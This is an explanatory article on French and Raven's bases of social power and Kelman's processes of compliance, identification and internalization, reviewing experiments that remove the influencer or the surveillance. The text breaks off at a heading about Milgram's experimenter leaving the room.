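# French and Raven's bases of social power and the quality of the compliance they produce

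## The six bases of power and the difference between complying and agreeing

The bases of social power are a classification, from social psychology, of the reasons people have for doing or believing what somebody else wants. The classification comes from *The Bases of Social Power*, a book chapter by the American psychologists John French and Bertram Raven (1959). They distinguished five bases for the power that one person (the influencer) has over another (the target): reward, coercion, legitimacy, expertise, and the target's identification with the influencer, which they called referent power. Raven later added information as a sixth base.

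French and Raven wanted to compare the types of power by the changes each produces. While a supervisor is watching, an employee who works faster because she is being watched looks the same as one who works faster because she thinks she should. When the supervisor leaves, the first employee may slow down.

### Power as potential influence

French and Raven treat influence as an event and power as a capacity. Something the influencer does pushes the target toward a change in behavior or opinion, and the same act usually stirs up some resistance. Influence is the push minus the resistance. Power is the largest value this difference could reach, given everything the influencer is able to do:

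*power = maximum, over all acts open to the influencer, of (push toward the change − resistance to the act)*

In their physical metaphor, "influence is kinetic power, just as power is potential influence." They give the example of a policeman on a street corner. He can stand there, or he can blow his whistle at a speeding motorist. His power over the motorist is the same either way, and when he only stands there he uses less of it. (He still uses some, since the sight of him may slow the motorist down. French and Raven count a person's mere presence as an act.)

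The formula applies to one target and one "system" at a time. A system is any part of the target's psychology that can change, such as a habit, an opinion or a goal. A manager may have a great deal of power over how employees behave and almost none over what they think. The result can also be negative, as when a small child does the opposite of what a parent asks.

Influence does not guarantee control, either. French and Raven distinguish resistance, which the influencer's own act provokes, from opposition, which comes from elsewhere. A boy may be annoyed by the way his mother ordered him to eat his spinach, and he may also dislike spinach. Either could lead him to refuse it, but only his annoyance at the order counts against her power.

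### The doctor and the patient

A doctor has prescribed a patient several months of tablets for tuberculosis. After a few weeks she feels well and wants to stop, but the doctor wants her to finish the course. What can he say to her?

A doctor can threaten a patient: "If you stop early, I will take you off my list of patients." This is coercive power, and the patient obeys because she expects to be punished for refusing. The punishment has to come from the doctor. "If you stop early, the disease will come back" sounds just as menacing, but it is a warning because the doctor does not cause the relapse. Its force comes from his knowledge.

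He can say, "Finish the course and I will waive the fee for your next visit." This is reward power, and she obeys because she expects a benefit. Reward and coercion can be hard to tell apart. If she had already been counting on a free visit, losing it may feel like a fine. French and Raven accept this, and say that which power he is using depends on how the target sees the situation.

A doctor can appeal to his position by telling a patient, "I am your doctor, and I am asking you to finish." Legitimate power like this works if she believes he has a right to ask and she has an obligation to go along. French and Raven trace such beliefs to several sources. A culture may grant the right to people of a certain age or caste. People who accept a hierarchy as right also accept the authority of its offices, which is why a judge may levy fines and a foreman may assign work. Someone the target already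 accepts may have delegated the authority, or voters may have conferred it. A promise can also create the obligation, whatever the doctor's rank, as when he says, "You told me last month that you would finish."

Referent power may work without a request. Suppose the doctor mentions that he had tuberculosis as a student and took every tablet. If the patient admires him or sees herself in him, she may finish her course because that is what someone like him does. If she finished it for his praise instead, French and Raven would call that reward power, because her satisfaction would depend on his response.

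A doctor who tells a patient, "Trust me, you need the whole course," is appealing to expert power. The patient acts on the belief that the doctor knows better, without understanding the doctor's reasons. French and Raven's examples are a client who takes an attorney's legal advice and a stranger who takes directions from a villager, so the expertise can be ordinary local knowledge.

The doctor can also explain that the patient feels well because the drugs have killed most of the bacteria, but that some are still alive and can multiply again if she stops now. If she finishes the course because this makes sense to her, the doctor has used informational power. She would have found the same explanation just as convincing in a leaflet.

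Because of that last feature, the 1959 chapter did not count information as a base. French and Raven had defined power as a property of a fairly stable relationship between two people. When a target accepts a fact because it fits what she already knows, or an argument because it is logical, her acceptance does not depend on the relationship, so they called this "informational influence" and kept it apart from expert power. They also saw that the two are hard to separate in practice. The patient cannot count the bacteria, so she takes the premises on the doctor's word, though she draws the conclusion herself. Most explanations by experts to laypeople are probably mixed in this way, and French and Raven thought that real instances of power rarely have a single source.

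Legitimacy is the other disputed entry on the list. The social psychologist Herbert Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, did not treat it as a separate base. He argued that in ordinary influence people act on their preferences, and even someone who gives in to a threat prefers complying to being punished. Legitimate authorities need only show that an act is required. But people judge whether it is required from signs such as the sanctions for disobedience, symbols of the group they belong to, and values that justify the demand, so legitimacy cuts across the other sources of power. French and Raven partly shared this view. They held that a threat provokes less resistance when the target thinks the influencer has a right to make it, and noted that "bribe" is a word for an illegitimate reward. Their separate category is still useful for describing a patient who faces no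 sanction and obeys only from duty.

### Why the target's beliefs matter

French and Raven define reward, coercive, legitimate and expert power by what the target perceives. Their account of coercion shows how literally they mean this:

*strength of coercive power = severity of the punishment × (chance of punishment for refusing − chance of punishment for complying)*

Both chances are the target's own estimates. Suppose the patient thinks there is an 80% chance that the doctor will drop her if she stops the tablets, and a 10% chance that he will drop her anyway because he is cutting down his patient list. The 70-point difference gives the threat some weight. If she then realizes that he cannot know whether she takes the tablets, her 80% estimate falls toward 10% and his coercive power nearly disappears, though the punishment is as severe as before. The same happens if she decides that he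 will drop her whatever she does. The formula does not include whether he has the authority to drop patients, so a bluff works as well as a real threat for as long as she believes it.

Psychologists have built a research method on this sort of bluff. In *The Bogus Pipeline*, Jones and Sigall tried to convince participants that a sham physiological device could measure the direction and strength of their feelings, then had them predict its readings of their attitudes. The idea was that people who believe in the device will not want it to contradict them, and so will answer more honestly than they would on paper. Jones and Sigall reported that, across four experiments, they were able to make the device credible.

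Expert power also depends on what the target believes. A leading tuberculosis specialist has none over a stranger on a train who doesn't know her job, while an impostor in a white coat may have a lot over someone who takes him for a doctor. French and Raven add that the target must trust the expert to tell the truth. A patient who is sure that her doctor knows his subject, but suspects that a drug's manufacturer is paying him, has reason to ignore his advice to take the drug.

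Referent power fits this pattern less neatly. It also depends on the target, but through her identification with the influencer, and French and Raven say she may be quite unaware of it. A survey that asks people why they went along with someone is therefore likely to undercount referent power.

### Complying, accepting, internalizing

Even if a patient takes every tablet, her behavior alone doesn't show whether the doctor has persuaded her. Public compliance means doing what someone asks without agreeing with it. Private acceptance is a change that persists when the influencer cannot observe the target. Internalization is a stronger form of private acceptance, in which the change fits the target's own values and no longer depends on the influencer.

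Kelman began with only two categories, public conformity and private acceptance, but found them too coarse. Religious converts and victims of "brainwashing" seemed to believe what they said, so they were doing more than conforming publicly. Yet their new beliefs were separate from their other values and needed constant support from other people. He therefore added a third process, identification, between compliance and internalization. Someone who complies acts as required when the influencer may be watching. Someone who identifies does so whenever the relationship is on her mind, whether or not she is watched. Someone who has internalized the behavior shows it whenever the values behind it are relevant, although other values can still override it.

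At least three patients could look alike in the consulting room but take their tablets for different reasons. One takes them on the days when a nurse visits. Another takes them faithfully because she thinks of herself as this doctor's good patient, and may lapse if he retires. A third takes them because she wants to be well and sees how they help. *Social Influence Theory*, a review of Kelman's work (Davlembayeva and Papagiannidis, 2026), gives following a doctor's prescriptions as an example of compliance. That may be right for many patients, though it cannot be right for all, and the review cites evidence that patients follow instructions better when they have close contact with the doctor and want his approval.

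People also move from one category to another. Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, observed that some people conform outwardly to a group's norms without ever accepting them, while others conform at first only because they want to belong and gradually come to accept the norms. A single measurement can be taken while a person's views are still changing.

### How researchers tell them apart

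The most direct way to measure how much a change depends on the influencer is to remove him. French and Raven define this dependence as the amount by which the change reverses once he is gone. They imagine three employees who each make 100 pieces a day until a supervisor orders them to make more, and all three go up to 115. When the supervisor leaves for a week, employee A drops back to 100, a dependence of 15 pieces, while B and C drop to 110, a dependence of 5. The supervisor comes back and output returns to 115. When he leaves again a month later, B falls to 110 as before, but C stays at 115 because he has come to feel that he ought to obey a legitimate order. C still depends on his supervisor, whose order is the reason for the extra work, but he no longer depends on being watched.

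A more thorough way of removing the influencer is to discredit him. *Social Conformity in Autism* describes an experiment in which participants took a memory test, saw the supposed answers of other people and of computer programs, and later retook the test after learning that those answers had been random. An error that survives this disclosure suggests that the influence changed what the person remembers. But the method is harsh, because participants who had sincerely trusted the answers would have good reason to abandon them, as would those who had only been going along.

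Researchers can also leave the influencer in place and remove the surveillance, usually by letting people answer in private. Much of this work builds on Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which participants judged the lengths of lines after several confederates all gave the same wrong answer. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, cite a version in which people followed the group's error on 43% of the critical trials when they answered aloud and on 12.5% when they answered privately. A control group under no pressure erred on 1%. The difference between the public and private rates suggests roughly 30 percentage points of compliance, and the difference between the private and control rates suggests 11 or 12 of acceptance.

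That arithmetic compares different people. Also, participants in the private condition wrote their answers while everyone else spoke, which may have made them feel like outsiders and pushed them away from the group. Sowden and colleagues tried to fix both problems. Their participants judged the shade of a gray square on a scale from 1 to 99, always after three confederates, and the instructions about who should speak and who should type changed from trial to trial. They found compliance and acceptance in the same individuals, though the sample was small, 21 women at one London college. They attribute the private effect to "informational influence," meaning that people treat others' answers as evidence. In French and Raven's scheme that is closer to expert power, since the participants heard answers but no reasons.

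The influencer's rank can affect the size of the gap between complying and agreeing. *Increased Conformity to Social Hierarchy Under Public Eyes* reports that people's preferences among abstract images shifted more toward those of a superior than those of an inferior, and that this difference was larger in public than when anonymity was guaranteed.

Outside the laboratory, surveillance is difficult to remove because measuring compliance often reintroduces it. Researchers who want to know whether patients take their medicine can ask them, count the leftover pills, test their blood, or fit the bottle with a cap that records each opening. The cap gives the most detailed record, provided that patients swallow what they take out. But patients who know about the cap may take more tablets to look good, as *Does Electronic Monitoring Influence Adherence to Medication?* points out, or fewer, because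 the new container disrupts their routine.

Tuberculosis programs have a health worker watch the patient swallow each dose. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Administered vs Directly Observed Therapy Effect on Microbiologic Failure* (Pasipanodya and Gumbo, 2013) pooled prospective studies and found observed treatment no better than self-administered treatment. It measured treatment failure, relapse and drug resistance, not the number of tablets taken, so it doesn't show how closely unobserved patients followed their treatment. But the result is evidence against the assumption that patients recover only if somebody watches them.

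A third method is to wait, on the theory that a change made for show will fade. In *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children*, 37 children rated faces, saw what their peers had supposedly said, and rated the faces again 24 hours later. Their ratings rose for faces that the peers had supposedly rated higher, compared with faces on which the peers had agreed with them, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Lower ratings from peers had no detectable effect after a day, so the evidence that conformity lasts is weak.

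Waiting can also mislead in the other direction. French and Raven discuss the "sleeper effect," in which an unreliable speaker changes few minds at first, but opinions later drift toward his position. This happens because listeners forget who the speaker was before they forget what he said. When experimenters reminded listeners of the speaker, their opinions moved back.

The remaining method is to measure something related to what the influencer asked for. Someone who has only complied has no reason to change her mind about anything else, whereas a belief she has integrated with her values should affect her other judgments. The tuberculosis patient who now understands why the tablets matter might finish a different prescription from a different doctor. Kelman looked for this effect in an experiment on a new program of science education. One recorded message linked the program to groups the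 listeners admired, and another explained how it would serve the value of personal responsibility. Kelman reported that the attitudes of listeners who heard the second message carried over more readily to other issues and depended less on having the speaker in mind.

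## What the theory predicts for each base

Suppose the tuberculosis patient's doctor has been counting her tablets every week and then stops. French and Raven predict what she will do next from the kind of power he has been using. They ask whether the change in her behavior depends on surveillance, and whether it depends on him in some other way, so that it would weaken if she forgot him, stopped admiring him or stopped believing him.

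Compliance can continue without surveillance and still depend on how a person sees whoever holds the power. A patient who trusts her doctor takes her tablets at home with nobody watching, but she may stop if she learns that his medical degree is fake.

Raven answered both questions for each base in a 1993 restatement of the theory. *Power*, a set of University of Oregon course notes, reduces his answers to yes or no. The table combines those answers with what French and Raven expected to happen over time. It assumes the patient has no other reason to take the tablets.

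| Base | Needs surveillance? | Depends on the doctor? | When he stops counting, she | Over time, the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | Yes | Yes | stops, because he can't tell whether to punish her | stays dependent on him |
| Reward | Yes | Yes | stops, because he can't tell whether she has earned the reward | may become independent if the rewards make her like him |
| Legitimate | No | Yes | carries on, because she thinks she ought to obey him | may come to rest on her own values |
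| Referent | No | Yes | carries on, because he would | may become independent quite quickly |
| Expert | No | Yes | carries on, because she trusts his judgment | tends to become independent |
| Informational | No | No | carries on, because she understands the reasons | is independent from the start |

In 1959, French and Raven made only the weaker claim that an argument leaves the target more independent than an expert's word does. They also acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested most of their hypotheses.

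In the theory, coercive and reward power both require surveillance. Legitimate, referent and expert power work without it, but the change still depends on the influencer, at least at first, so it does not yet count as internalization. People often summarize the theory as saying that coercion produces surface compliance and every other base produces internalization, which is about right for coercion and information but wrong for the other four bases.

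Legitimate power comes closest to fitting the summary. In French and Raven's account, the doctor's request activates a value the patient already holds, such as the belief that patients should do as their doctors ask. Later the behavior may become tied directly to her values and no longer depend on the doctor. She might come to feel that anyone with an infectious disease ought to finish treatment, whoever is asking. French and Raven expect such a change to be stable because a person's values vary less than her surroundings.

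A change that doesn't depend on the influencer can still be reversed. The theory predicts that a patient who takes her tablets because of her doctor's argument won't stop merely because the doctor has gone, but she may stop if she hears a better argument, or one that only sounds better.

French and Raven illustrate coercion with a clothes presser whom Coch and French had observed in a factory. As her efficiency rose above the group's average, the other workers began to scapegoat her, and her output leveled off. Once she was away from them, it rose sharply. Her restraint therefore depended on the group, but the case can't show whether the other workers' surveillance or their company had held her back, because she escaped both when she left the room.

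The bases also differ in range, which is how many parts of a person's life the influencer can affect. French and Raven expected referent power to have the broadest range. A patient who wants to be like her doctor may adopt his politics as well as follow his advice about tablets. Expert power covers only the subjects on which the target thinks the expert knows better. French and Raven mention eminent physicists who learned painfully that their authority did not extend to international politics. An expert who oversteps may also lose some of the power he had, they add, so a patient whose doctor starts advising her on her mortgage may come to doubt his advice about tablets.

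### Why reward and coercion part over time

At first, reward and coercion work in much the same way. The effect of either depends on how much complying changes the target's chance of receiving the reward or punishment. French and Raven use this to explain why paying factory workers by the piece often raises output more than merit ratings do. A worker on piece rates is nearly certain to earn more if she speeds up and nearly certain not to if she doesn't. Suppose that under a merit system she thinks she has a 60% chance of a raise if she works faster and a 45% chance if she doesn't. Working faster then adds only 15 percentage points to her chance, so a raise of the same size will motivate her less.

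Reward and coercion then diverge because they make the target feel differently about the influencer. A patient whose doctor keeps waiving fees comes to like him more and may also come to identify with him. That identification gives him referent power, which does not need surveillance. French and Raven attribute this effect to rewards the patient receives, not to promises, and they assume that she thinks it proper for the doctor to offer them.

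Threats make the influencer less attractive and give the target a reason to leave. French and Raven conclude that someone who relies on threats must also keep people from leaving. A patient threatened by her doctor may register with another one, if she can, instead of finishing her tablets. Surveillance is probably also harder under coercion than under reward, because a patient who expects punishment has reason to hide her leftover tablets, while one who expects a reward has reason to show the doctor her empty bottle.

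For reward, the theory predicts how her liking for the doctor will change. She could grow fond of him and still see the tablets as something she takes for the money.

French and Raven allow one exception for coercion, which can produce lasting change by way of referent power. In brainwashing, they say, the changes that captors force on a prisoner depend on the captors, but these changes can lead him to identify with his captors. His ideology may then change in further ways that no longer depend on them.

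### Raven's later subdivisions

According to the University of Oregon notes, Raven later split reward and coercion into impersonal forms, such as money, promotions and grades, and personal forms, which are the influencer's approval and rejection. The waived fee is an impersonal reward, and would be worth the same to the patient if she disliked the doctor. A "well done" is a personal reward, and works only if she cares what he thinks of her. Personal reward therefore tends to occur alongside referent power, which makes the two difficult to separate in practice, but they lead to different predictions. The doctor has to find out what the patient did if she wants his praise, but not if she wants to be like him.

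Legitimate power now has four forms. Someone may have a right to ask because of:

- **position**, as when the doctor says, "I am your doctor";
- **reciprocity**, as when he says, "I stayed late to see you, so please do this for me";
- **equity**, as when he says, "You missed three appointments, and you owe me some effort to make up for it";
- **dependence**, as when the patient says, "I can't read this label, so would you go through it with me?"

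Only the first form requires rank. Dependence gives power to the weaker party, because many people feel obliged to help someone who cannot manage alone. The forms that don't require rank complicate the prediction that legitimate power produces stable change. A patient who believes in obeying doctors has a lasting reason to comply, but one who takes her tablets to return a favor may feel after a week that she has repaid it.

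Referent and expert power each have a negative form, in which people move away from what the influencer wants. They may want to be unlike him (negative referent power) or distrust him enough to do the opposite of what he recommends (negative expert power). Like the positive forms, these should work without surveillance. For example, a patient who thinks her doctor is lying to her may throw her tablets away at home, where the doctor can't see her.

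Finally, information can be direct or indirect. The doctor's explanation of the surviving bacteria is direct. With indirect information, the influencer hints at something or arranges for the target to hear it from a third party. The Oregon notes associate this approach with influencing superiors. For example, a nurse who thinks a dose is too high might mention to the doctor that the patient has lost a lot of weight, and let him draw the conclusion.

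### Kelman's three processes

French and Raven started from kinds of power and asked what change each produces. Herbert Kelman worked in the opposite direction. *Processes of Opinion Change* (Kelman, 1961) proposes three antecedents that determine whether influence takes the form of compliance, identification or internalization, and three consequents that help identify which one occurred. The table lists the antecedents first.

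| | Compliance | Identification | Internalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What concerns the target | How others will react | A relationship that is part of her self-image | Whether the behavior fits her values |
| Source of the influencer's power | Control over things she needs ("means control") | Attractiveness | Credibility |
| How he brings the behavior about | He limits her choices | He makes clear what her role requires | He shows her how it serves her goals |
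| When she shows the behavior | When he may find out about it | When the relationship is on her mind | When the values behind it are relevant |
| When she gives it up | When it stops bringing social rewards | When it stops sustaining the relationship | When something else serves her values better |
| What the behavior belongs to | The demands of one setting | A role | Her own system of values |

Kelman calls an influencer attractive when the target gets something from defining herself in relation to him, whether or not he is likable. She may want to be like him, which French and Raven call referent power. But Kelman also includes reciprocal roles, such as those of patient and doctor. Someone who sees herself as her doctor's good patient need not want to be like a doctor. French and Raven would probably class part of the doctor's influence as legitimate power, since she is meeting what she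 sees as an obligation.

Kelman warned against equating internalization with rationality. A person with an authoritarian outlook may adopt a racist belief because it fits his irrational view of the world, and Kelman counted that as internalization too.

An influencer does not always want internalization. Kelman observed that people who internalize an expert's recommendations typically modify them to suit their own circumstances. That may be fine for advice about exercise, but a tuberculosis patient who takes her tablets because she wants to feel well might decide to skip them on days when they make her sick, and her doctor may prefer that she simply obey.

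In later work, Kelman and Lee Hamilton made a similar point about whole societies. They argued that authorities who want control benefit most from identification, because people who identify with their role as citizens need less watching than people who merely comply. They also question orders less than people who have internalized the society's values, who judge for themselves whether an order is consistent with those values.

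Kelman and Hamilton found some support for this in research conducted after Lieutenant William Calley was convicted for his part in the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed Vietnamese civilians. In a 1976 survey in Boston, people who related to the state mainly through its values were more willing to disobey illegitimate orders. People who related to it mainly through rules or through their role as citizens were more inclined to obey, and to deny that people are personally responsible for what they do under orders. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show how respondents would have acted if given such an order.

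### Where Kelman disagrees with French and Raven

Kelman groups rewards and punishments under means control and expects both to produce compliance. His model could explain a patient's growing fondness for a generous doctor as a move from compliance to identification. But French and Raven's model predicts that rewards will tend to have this effect and threats the opposite one, while Kelman's does not.

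The theories also differ on how long identification keeps a change tied to the influencer. French and Raven thought that some referent change probably becomes independent of the influencer quite rapidly. Kelman thought that it stays tied to the relationship and separate from the person's other values, in extreme cases "almost like a foreign body within the person." French and Raven should therefore expect more of a brainwashed prisoner's new ideology to survive his release than Kelman would.

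The disagreement about expertise matters most for the claim that the source of power determines whether people come to agree. Kelman says that influencers are credible if they are likely to know the truth and likely to tell it, and that people tend to internalize influence based on credibility. French and Raven say that expert power requires people to believe the same two things about the influencer, but they expect the resulting change to depend on the expert, at least at first.

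French and Raven predict that a patient who takes her tablets because of her doctor's expert power will lose her reason to take them if she learns that he bought his degree. If she has internalized the treatment, it should no longer matter to her who recommended it.

Which of these descriptions fits the patient depends on what the doctor told her. Credibility is only one of Kelman's three antecedents of internalization. The influencer must also engage the target's values and show how the behavior serves them. The doctor does very little of this by saying "Trust me, you need the whole course," and much more by explaining about the surviving bacteria, which is informational power in French and Raven's terms. Kelman's typical credible speaker is thus an expert who gives reasons, which helps explain why his influence outlasts his presence.

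Under Kelman's rule, people give up an internalized behavior when they no longer see it as the best path to what they value. A patient who had only her doctor's word that the tablets were that path loses her evidence when she finds out about the degree. On this reading, both theories predict that she will stop taking them, and they differ mainly in what they call her earlier state. French and Raven's terms are more useful here because they separate believing a claim from believing the person who makes it. Kelman's "credibility" covers both, and may have encouraged the mistaken idea that expert power produces internalization.

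In a direct test, an expert would give advice without reasons, and the experimenters would then discredit him. Kelman's own experiment on credibility removed the speaker from listeners' sight and thoughts, which is a milder test than giving them a reason to disbelieve him.

### Turner's objection

In the bases described so far, the influencer already has something that the target wants, admires or trusts. In *Explaining the nature of power* (2005), the social psychologist John Turner asked how the influencer got it. He argued that people first come to see themselves as a group, which allows them to influence one another. Influence then gives them power, and power brings control of resources. This reverses the theory he described as standard, in which control of resources gives people power, power gives them influence, and mutual influence binds them into a group.

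A strike fits Turner's order well. Workers who see themselves as a group can persuade each other to walk out, and acting together gives them power over their employer that none of them had alone. They don't need to control the payroll to gain this power, but they may use it to win a say over pay.

Turner replaced French and Raven's list with three processes, summarized in Brauer and Bourhis's *Social power* (2006). Persuasion is the capacity to convince people that a decision is right. Authority is control that a group's own norms allow. Both work mainly on people who share the influencer's group identity. Coercion is control against people's will, and is more likely between groups than within one. It also tends to be self-defeating, because it undermines persuasion and authority and gives its targets a reason to unite against whoever is coercing them.

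Research on minorities adds to the objection. David and Turner's *Self-categorization principles underlying majority and minority influence* describes earlier work in which a minority within a group changed the majority's judgments somewhat, although it had less power by all the usual criteria. If influence came only from controlling what others need, the minority should not have had this effect.

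Another argument is that a resource gives power over someone only to the extent that they value it. Overbeck (2010), in *Concepts and Historical Perspectives on Power*, illustrates this with two junior professors whose senior colleagues will decide whether they get tenure. One has built her identity around her career, while the other regards his as just a job and cares mainly about his painting. The senior colleagues control tenure in both cases, but it gives them much less power over the painter.

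French and Raven can answer much of this objection. They defined the strength of reward power by the size of the reward as the target sees it, so they too would say that tenure gives the senior colleagues little power over the painter. But they do not explain why he sees tenure as a small reward, and identity helps to explain that.

More importantly, most of French and Raven's bases do not rest on control of resources. They reserve "means control" for reward and coercion, where the influencer provides the benefit or the punishment. Legitimate power comes from the target's values. Referent power comes from the target's identification with a person or a group, which is close to Turner's starting point. A minority that wins over a majority with good arguments uses informational influence, which requires no control over what the majority needs. Overbeck instead treats all the bases as resources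 that make others dependent on whoever holds them, and on that reading Turner's objection applies to the whole typology. But French and Raven's definitions rest on what the target believes and feels, which counts against Overbeck's reading.

The two theories also mean different things by "power". French and Raven treat it as a potential, so they ask what would happen if one person made a demand of another today. Turner asks how people came to be in a position to make demands. Both questions can apply to the same case. A dictator cannot threaten anyone until he has persuaded soldiers to follow him, and Turner's theory deals with how he does that. A dissident facing those soldiers obeys because of the threat, and French and Raven predict that he will stop obeying when the soldiers can no longer see him, however the dictator won them over.

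The effect of surveillance depends on group identity. French and Raven say that surveillance does not change how dependent the target is on the influencer under legitimate, referent or expert power. This suggests that watching people who would have cooperated anyway only wastes effort. But if they cooperate because of a shared identity, watching them could damage that cooperation.

*Watching over your own* (2010) reports two studies of this possibility. In the first, with 80 participants, people saw a leader from their own group who imposed heavy surveillance as no more a member of the team than leaders who did not share their identity. The second, with 84 participants, repeated the result and found that the surveillance also made people less willing to work for the group, partly because they regarded it as an invasion of privacy. The surveillance was unnecessary in both studies, which may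 matter a great deal. French and Raven could explain the result by saying that the leader had gone beyond what people saw as legitimate, which they expected to reduce both liking and power. But the result means that a doctor whose patient already trusts him may do worse by starting to count her tablets than by leaving her alone.

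## Experiments that removed the influencer or the surveillance

French and Raven's predictions mostly concern what people do after the influencer has left or stopped watching. A few experiments have removed the influencer or ended the surveillance.

French had addressed this question before the 1959 chapter, in a study published in 1944 that distinguished pressure people accept from pressure they reject. Behavior that begins under accepted pressure becomes fairly independent of the influencer, while behavior that begins under rejected pressure stops as soon as the influencer withdraws it. According to Kelman's 1953 review, French found that acceptance depended on whether people saw the influencer as friendly or hostile. Lippitt and White found more acceptance under democratic leaders than under autocratic ones, and Frank found more when he used little pressure and proceeded step by step.

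Kelman thought a reward could also pressure people. If it left them too little choice, they might do what was needed to earn it but resent the person who offered it.

### Comic books and a free film

Kelman tested this idea on 246 seventh-graders in nine classes at a junior high school in New Haven, Connecticut. In preliminary interviews, most children had preferred "fantastic hero" comics, such as Superman, to jungle comics, such as Tarzan. Kelman tried to persuade the seventh-graders that jungle comics were better reading for younger children.

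A woman first gave each class six stories from hero comics and six from jungle comics, which the children rated on a five-point scale. A day or two later, two men visited the class while the teacher was away. One announced that a publisher of hero comics would give a copy of *Huckleberry Finn* to anyone who wrote in favor of them. The other argued for jungle comics, then asked the children to write two short essays giving their own opinions.

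Just before the children started writing, he gave the classes different instructions. In three classes, the control group, he only reminded the children about the free book. In three others he said that he had a few passes, usually five, to a film of *Huckleberry Finn*, and that children who wrote good essays in favor of jungle comics might get one. A child who did so would give up a guaranteed book for a chance at the film. In the last three classes he promised both the book and a pass to everybody who wrote a good essay in favor of jungle comics, and said the whole class could watch the film during school hours.

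The woman returned with a similar questionnaire a week after the first, which was five or six days after the talk. She said nothing about the essays.

| Group | Wrote both essays in favor of jungle comics | Average change in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 32 of 76 (42%) | 0.73 |
| Uncertain reward | 49 of 72 (68%) | 4.52 |
| Assured reward | 61 of 76 (80%) | 2.56 |

Each point in the last column means that a child's rating of one of the twelve stories moved one step in the speaker's direction. The averages cover the 192 children who attended all three sessions.

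The assured reward produced the most conformity, but children offered it changed their ratings only a little more than half as much as those offered a chance of a pass. The control group changed least, so strong pressure did not leave children less persuaded than no pressure. The assured reward got many more children to write what the speaker wanted, but it did not produce a correspondingly large change in what they thought a few days later.

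The uncertain-reward group and the control group differed by 3.79 points, or about 0.55 within-class standard deviations (p < .002). The comparison between the two reward groups matters more for the argument about pressure, but they differed by only 1.96 points, or about 0.28 standard deviations (p < .07). This difference became significant (p < .03) when Kelman adjusted for the different numbers of children who had conformed. But the adjustment may exaggerate the difference. The assured reward presumably won over some reluctant children who would not have conformed for only a chance of a reward, so the conformists in the two groups were not comparable.

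Kelman also assigned whole classes, rather than individual children, to each group. He acknowledged that a strict test would compare the variation between treatments with the variation between classes. On his figures the ratio is about 3.6, and it would have to reach 19 to be significant. With only nine classes, only a very large effect could have passed that test.

Kelman explained why the surer reward changed fewer minds by what people think to themselves as they say something. A child writing in favor of jungle comics might think of new reasons to prefer them, and she could remember those reasons later, when the speaker was gone. Or she might think about how much she disliked being told what to write.

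He found some evidence of both. Two raters who did not know each child's group judged the conforming essays from the uncertain-reward group to be better overall and to have more new arguments. On an anonymous questionnaire straight after the essays, children in the assured-reward group reported more distracting or hostile thoughts, such as wishing they could do something else or looking for reasons why jungle comics were worse. They also rated the speaker as less friendly, even though he had promised them all a prize.

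That last result seems to contradict French and Raven, who expected rewards to make the influencer more attractive. But they were thinking of rewards that people had received and thought proper. Kelman did not hand out the prizes until the experiment was over, and he suspected that the children felt the man was bribing them.

Resentment is only one possible explanation. Children competing for five passes had a reason to write better essays, and children choosing between a certain book and a possible film had a reason to think harder. Resentment best explains the shift among children who wrote in favor of hero comics. Even those in the uncertain-reward group moved about two points toward jungle comics, while those in the other two groups moved about one point away. But resentment can't explain why the control group, which was under little pressure, wrote weaker essays than the uncertain-reward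 group. Kelman concluded that competition, indecision and resentment had probably all played a part.

In French and Raven's terms, the assured reward gave the speaker more reward power, because complying made a bigger difference to a child's chance of getting the prize. As they would predict, the assured reward had a strong effect on the essays, which he could read, and a much weaker one on ratings that earned no reward. These effects are harder to measure because the control group had also heard an offer of a reward, the free book, for disagreeing with the speaker. No group heard his talk without a prize on offer.

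### Four speakers and three questionnaires

The comic-book experiment varied the strength of one kind of power, while an experiment Kelman published in 1958 compared different kinds. The participants were Black college freshmen, probably at Morgan State College, whose psychology chairman Kelman thanked for making data collection easier. The topic was an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation.

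Each student heard one of four recorded interviews. As Kelman later described the speakers, one seemed to control things the students needed, a second seemed attractive, meaning that a relationship with him seemed worth having, and a third seemed credible. The fourth speaker was low in all three qualities and served as the comparison.

The students then answered three questionnaires about their attitudes. During the first, the speaker was on their minds and could find out their answers. During the second, he was on their minds but would not find out their answers. During the third, he would not find out their answers and nothing drew their attention to him. In Kelman's terms, agreeing with the speaker on only the first would indicate compliance, on only the first two identification, and on all three internalization.

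The results followed Kelman's predictions. In simplified form, the change in attitude appeared in these conditions:

| The speaker's power came from | Speaker could see the answers | Speaker on students' minds, but could not see the answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of resources | Yes | No | No |
| Attractiveness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |

This experiment is the closest Kelman's work comes to directly testing the claim that the source of power determines the quality of the change. The speaker's power differed between groups, and each student's answers under surveillance could be compared with their answers without it. The design also makes some simpler explanations unlikely. If students had just lost interest by a later questionnaire, agreement with the credible speaker should have faded too. A wish to appear consistent would have worked against Kelman's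 prediction by keeping the first group in agreement after the surveillance stopped.

Kelman's 2006 account gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so "No" in the table may mean that the effect disappeared completely or that it declined modestly. The distinction matters in practice because a manager who loses all of his influence when he leaves the office has a different problem from one who loses a fifth of it.

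The experiment also doesn't test some of French and Raven's distinctions. Control of resources includes both rewards and punishments, so the result can't show whether reward power and coercive power differ. The credible speaker may have persuaded the students with his reasons as well as his reputation, so the result can't separate informational power from expert power either.

### Changing the message

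In an experiment on science education published in 1960, Kelman kept the speaker's power the same and varied the message. One version linked a new program to groups the listeners admired, and the other linked it to the value of personal responsibility. Listeners who heard about responsibility had attitudes that depended less on the speaker and carried over to other issues. Their attitudes were also more flexible and complex, which Kelman took as a further sign of internalization.

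The result supports his model but complicates the claim about sources of power. If the same speaker can produce identification with one message and internalization with another, the kind of change he produces must depend on what he says as well as on the source of his power. An employer who could dismiss an employee might still convince her with a good explanation, and she might go on believing it after leaving the company. French and Raven can account for this by saying that he used informational power, although he also had coercive power. Their prediction then applies only to the kind of power an influencer uses.

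The message about responsibility gave listeners more information about what the program would do, which could also explain the result. People who know more about a subject may hold more complex opinions on it whether or not their values are involved.

### When Milgram's experimenter left the room

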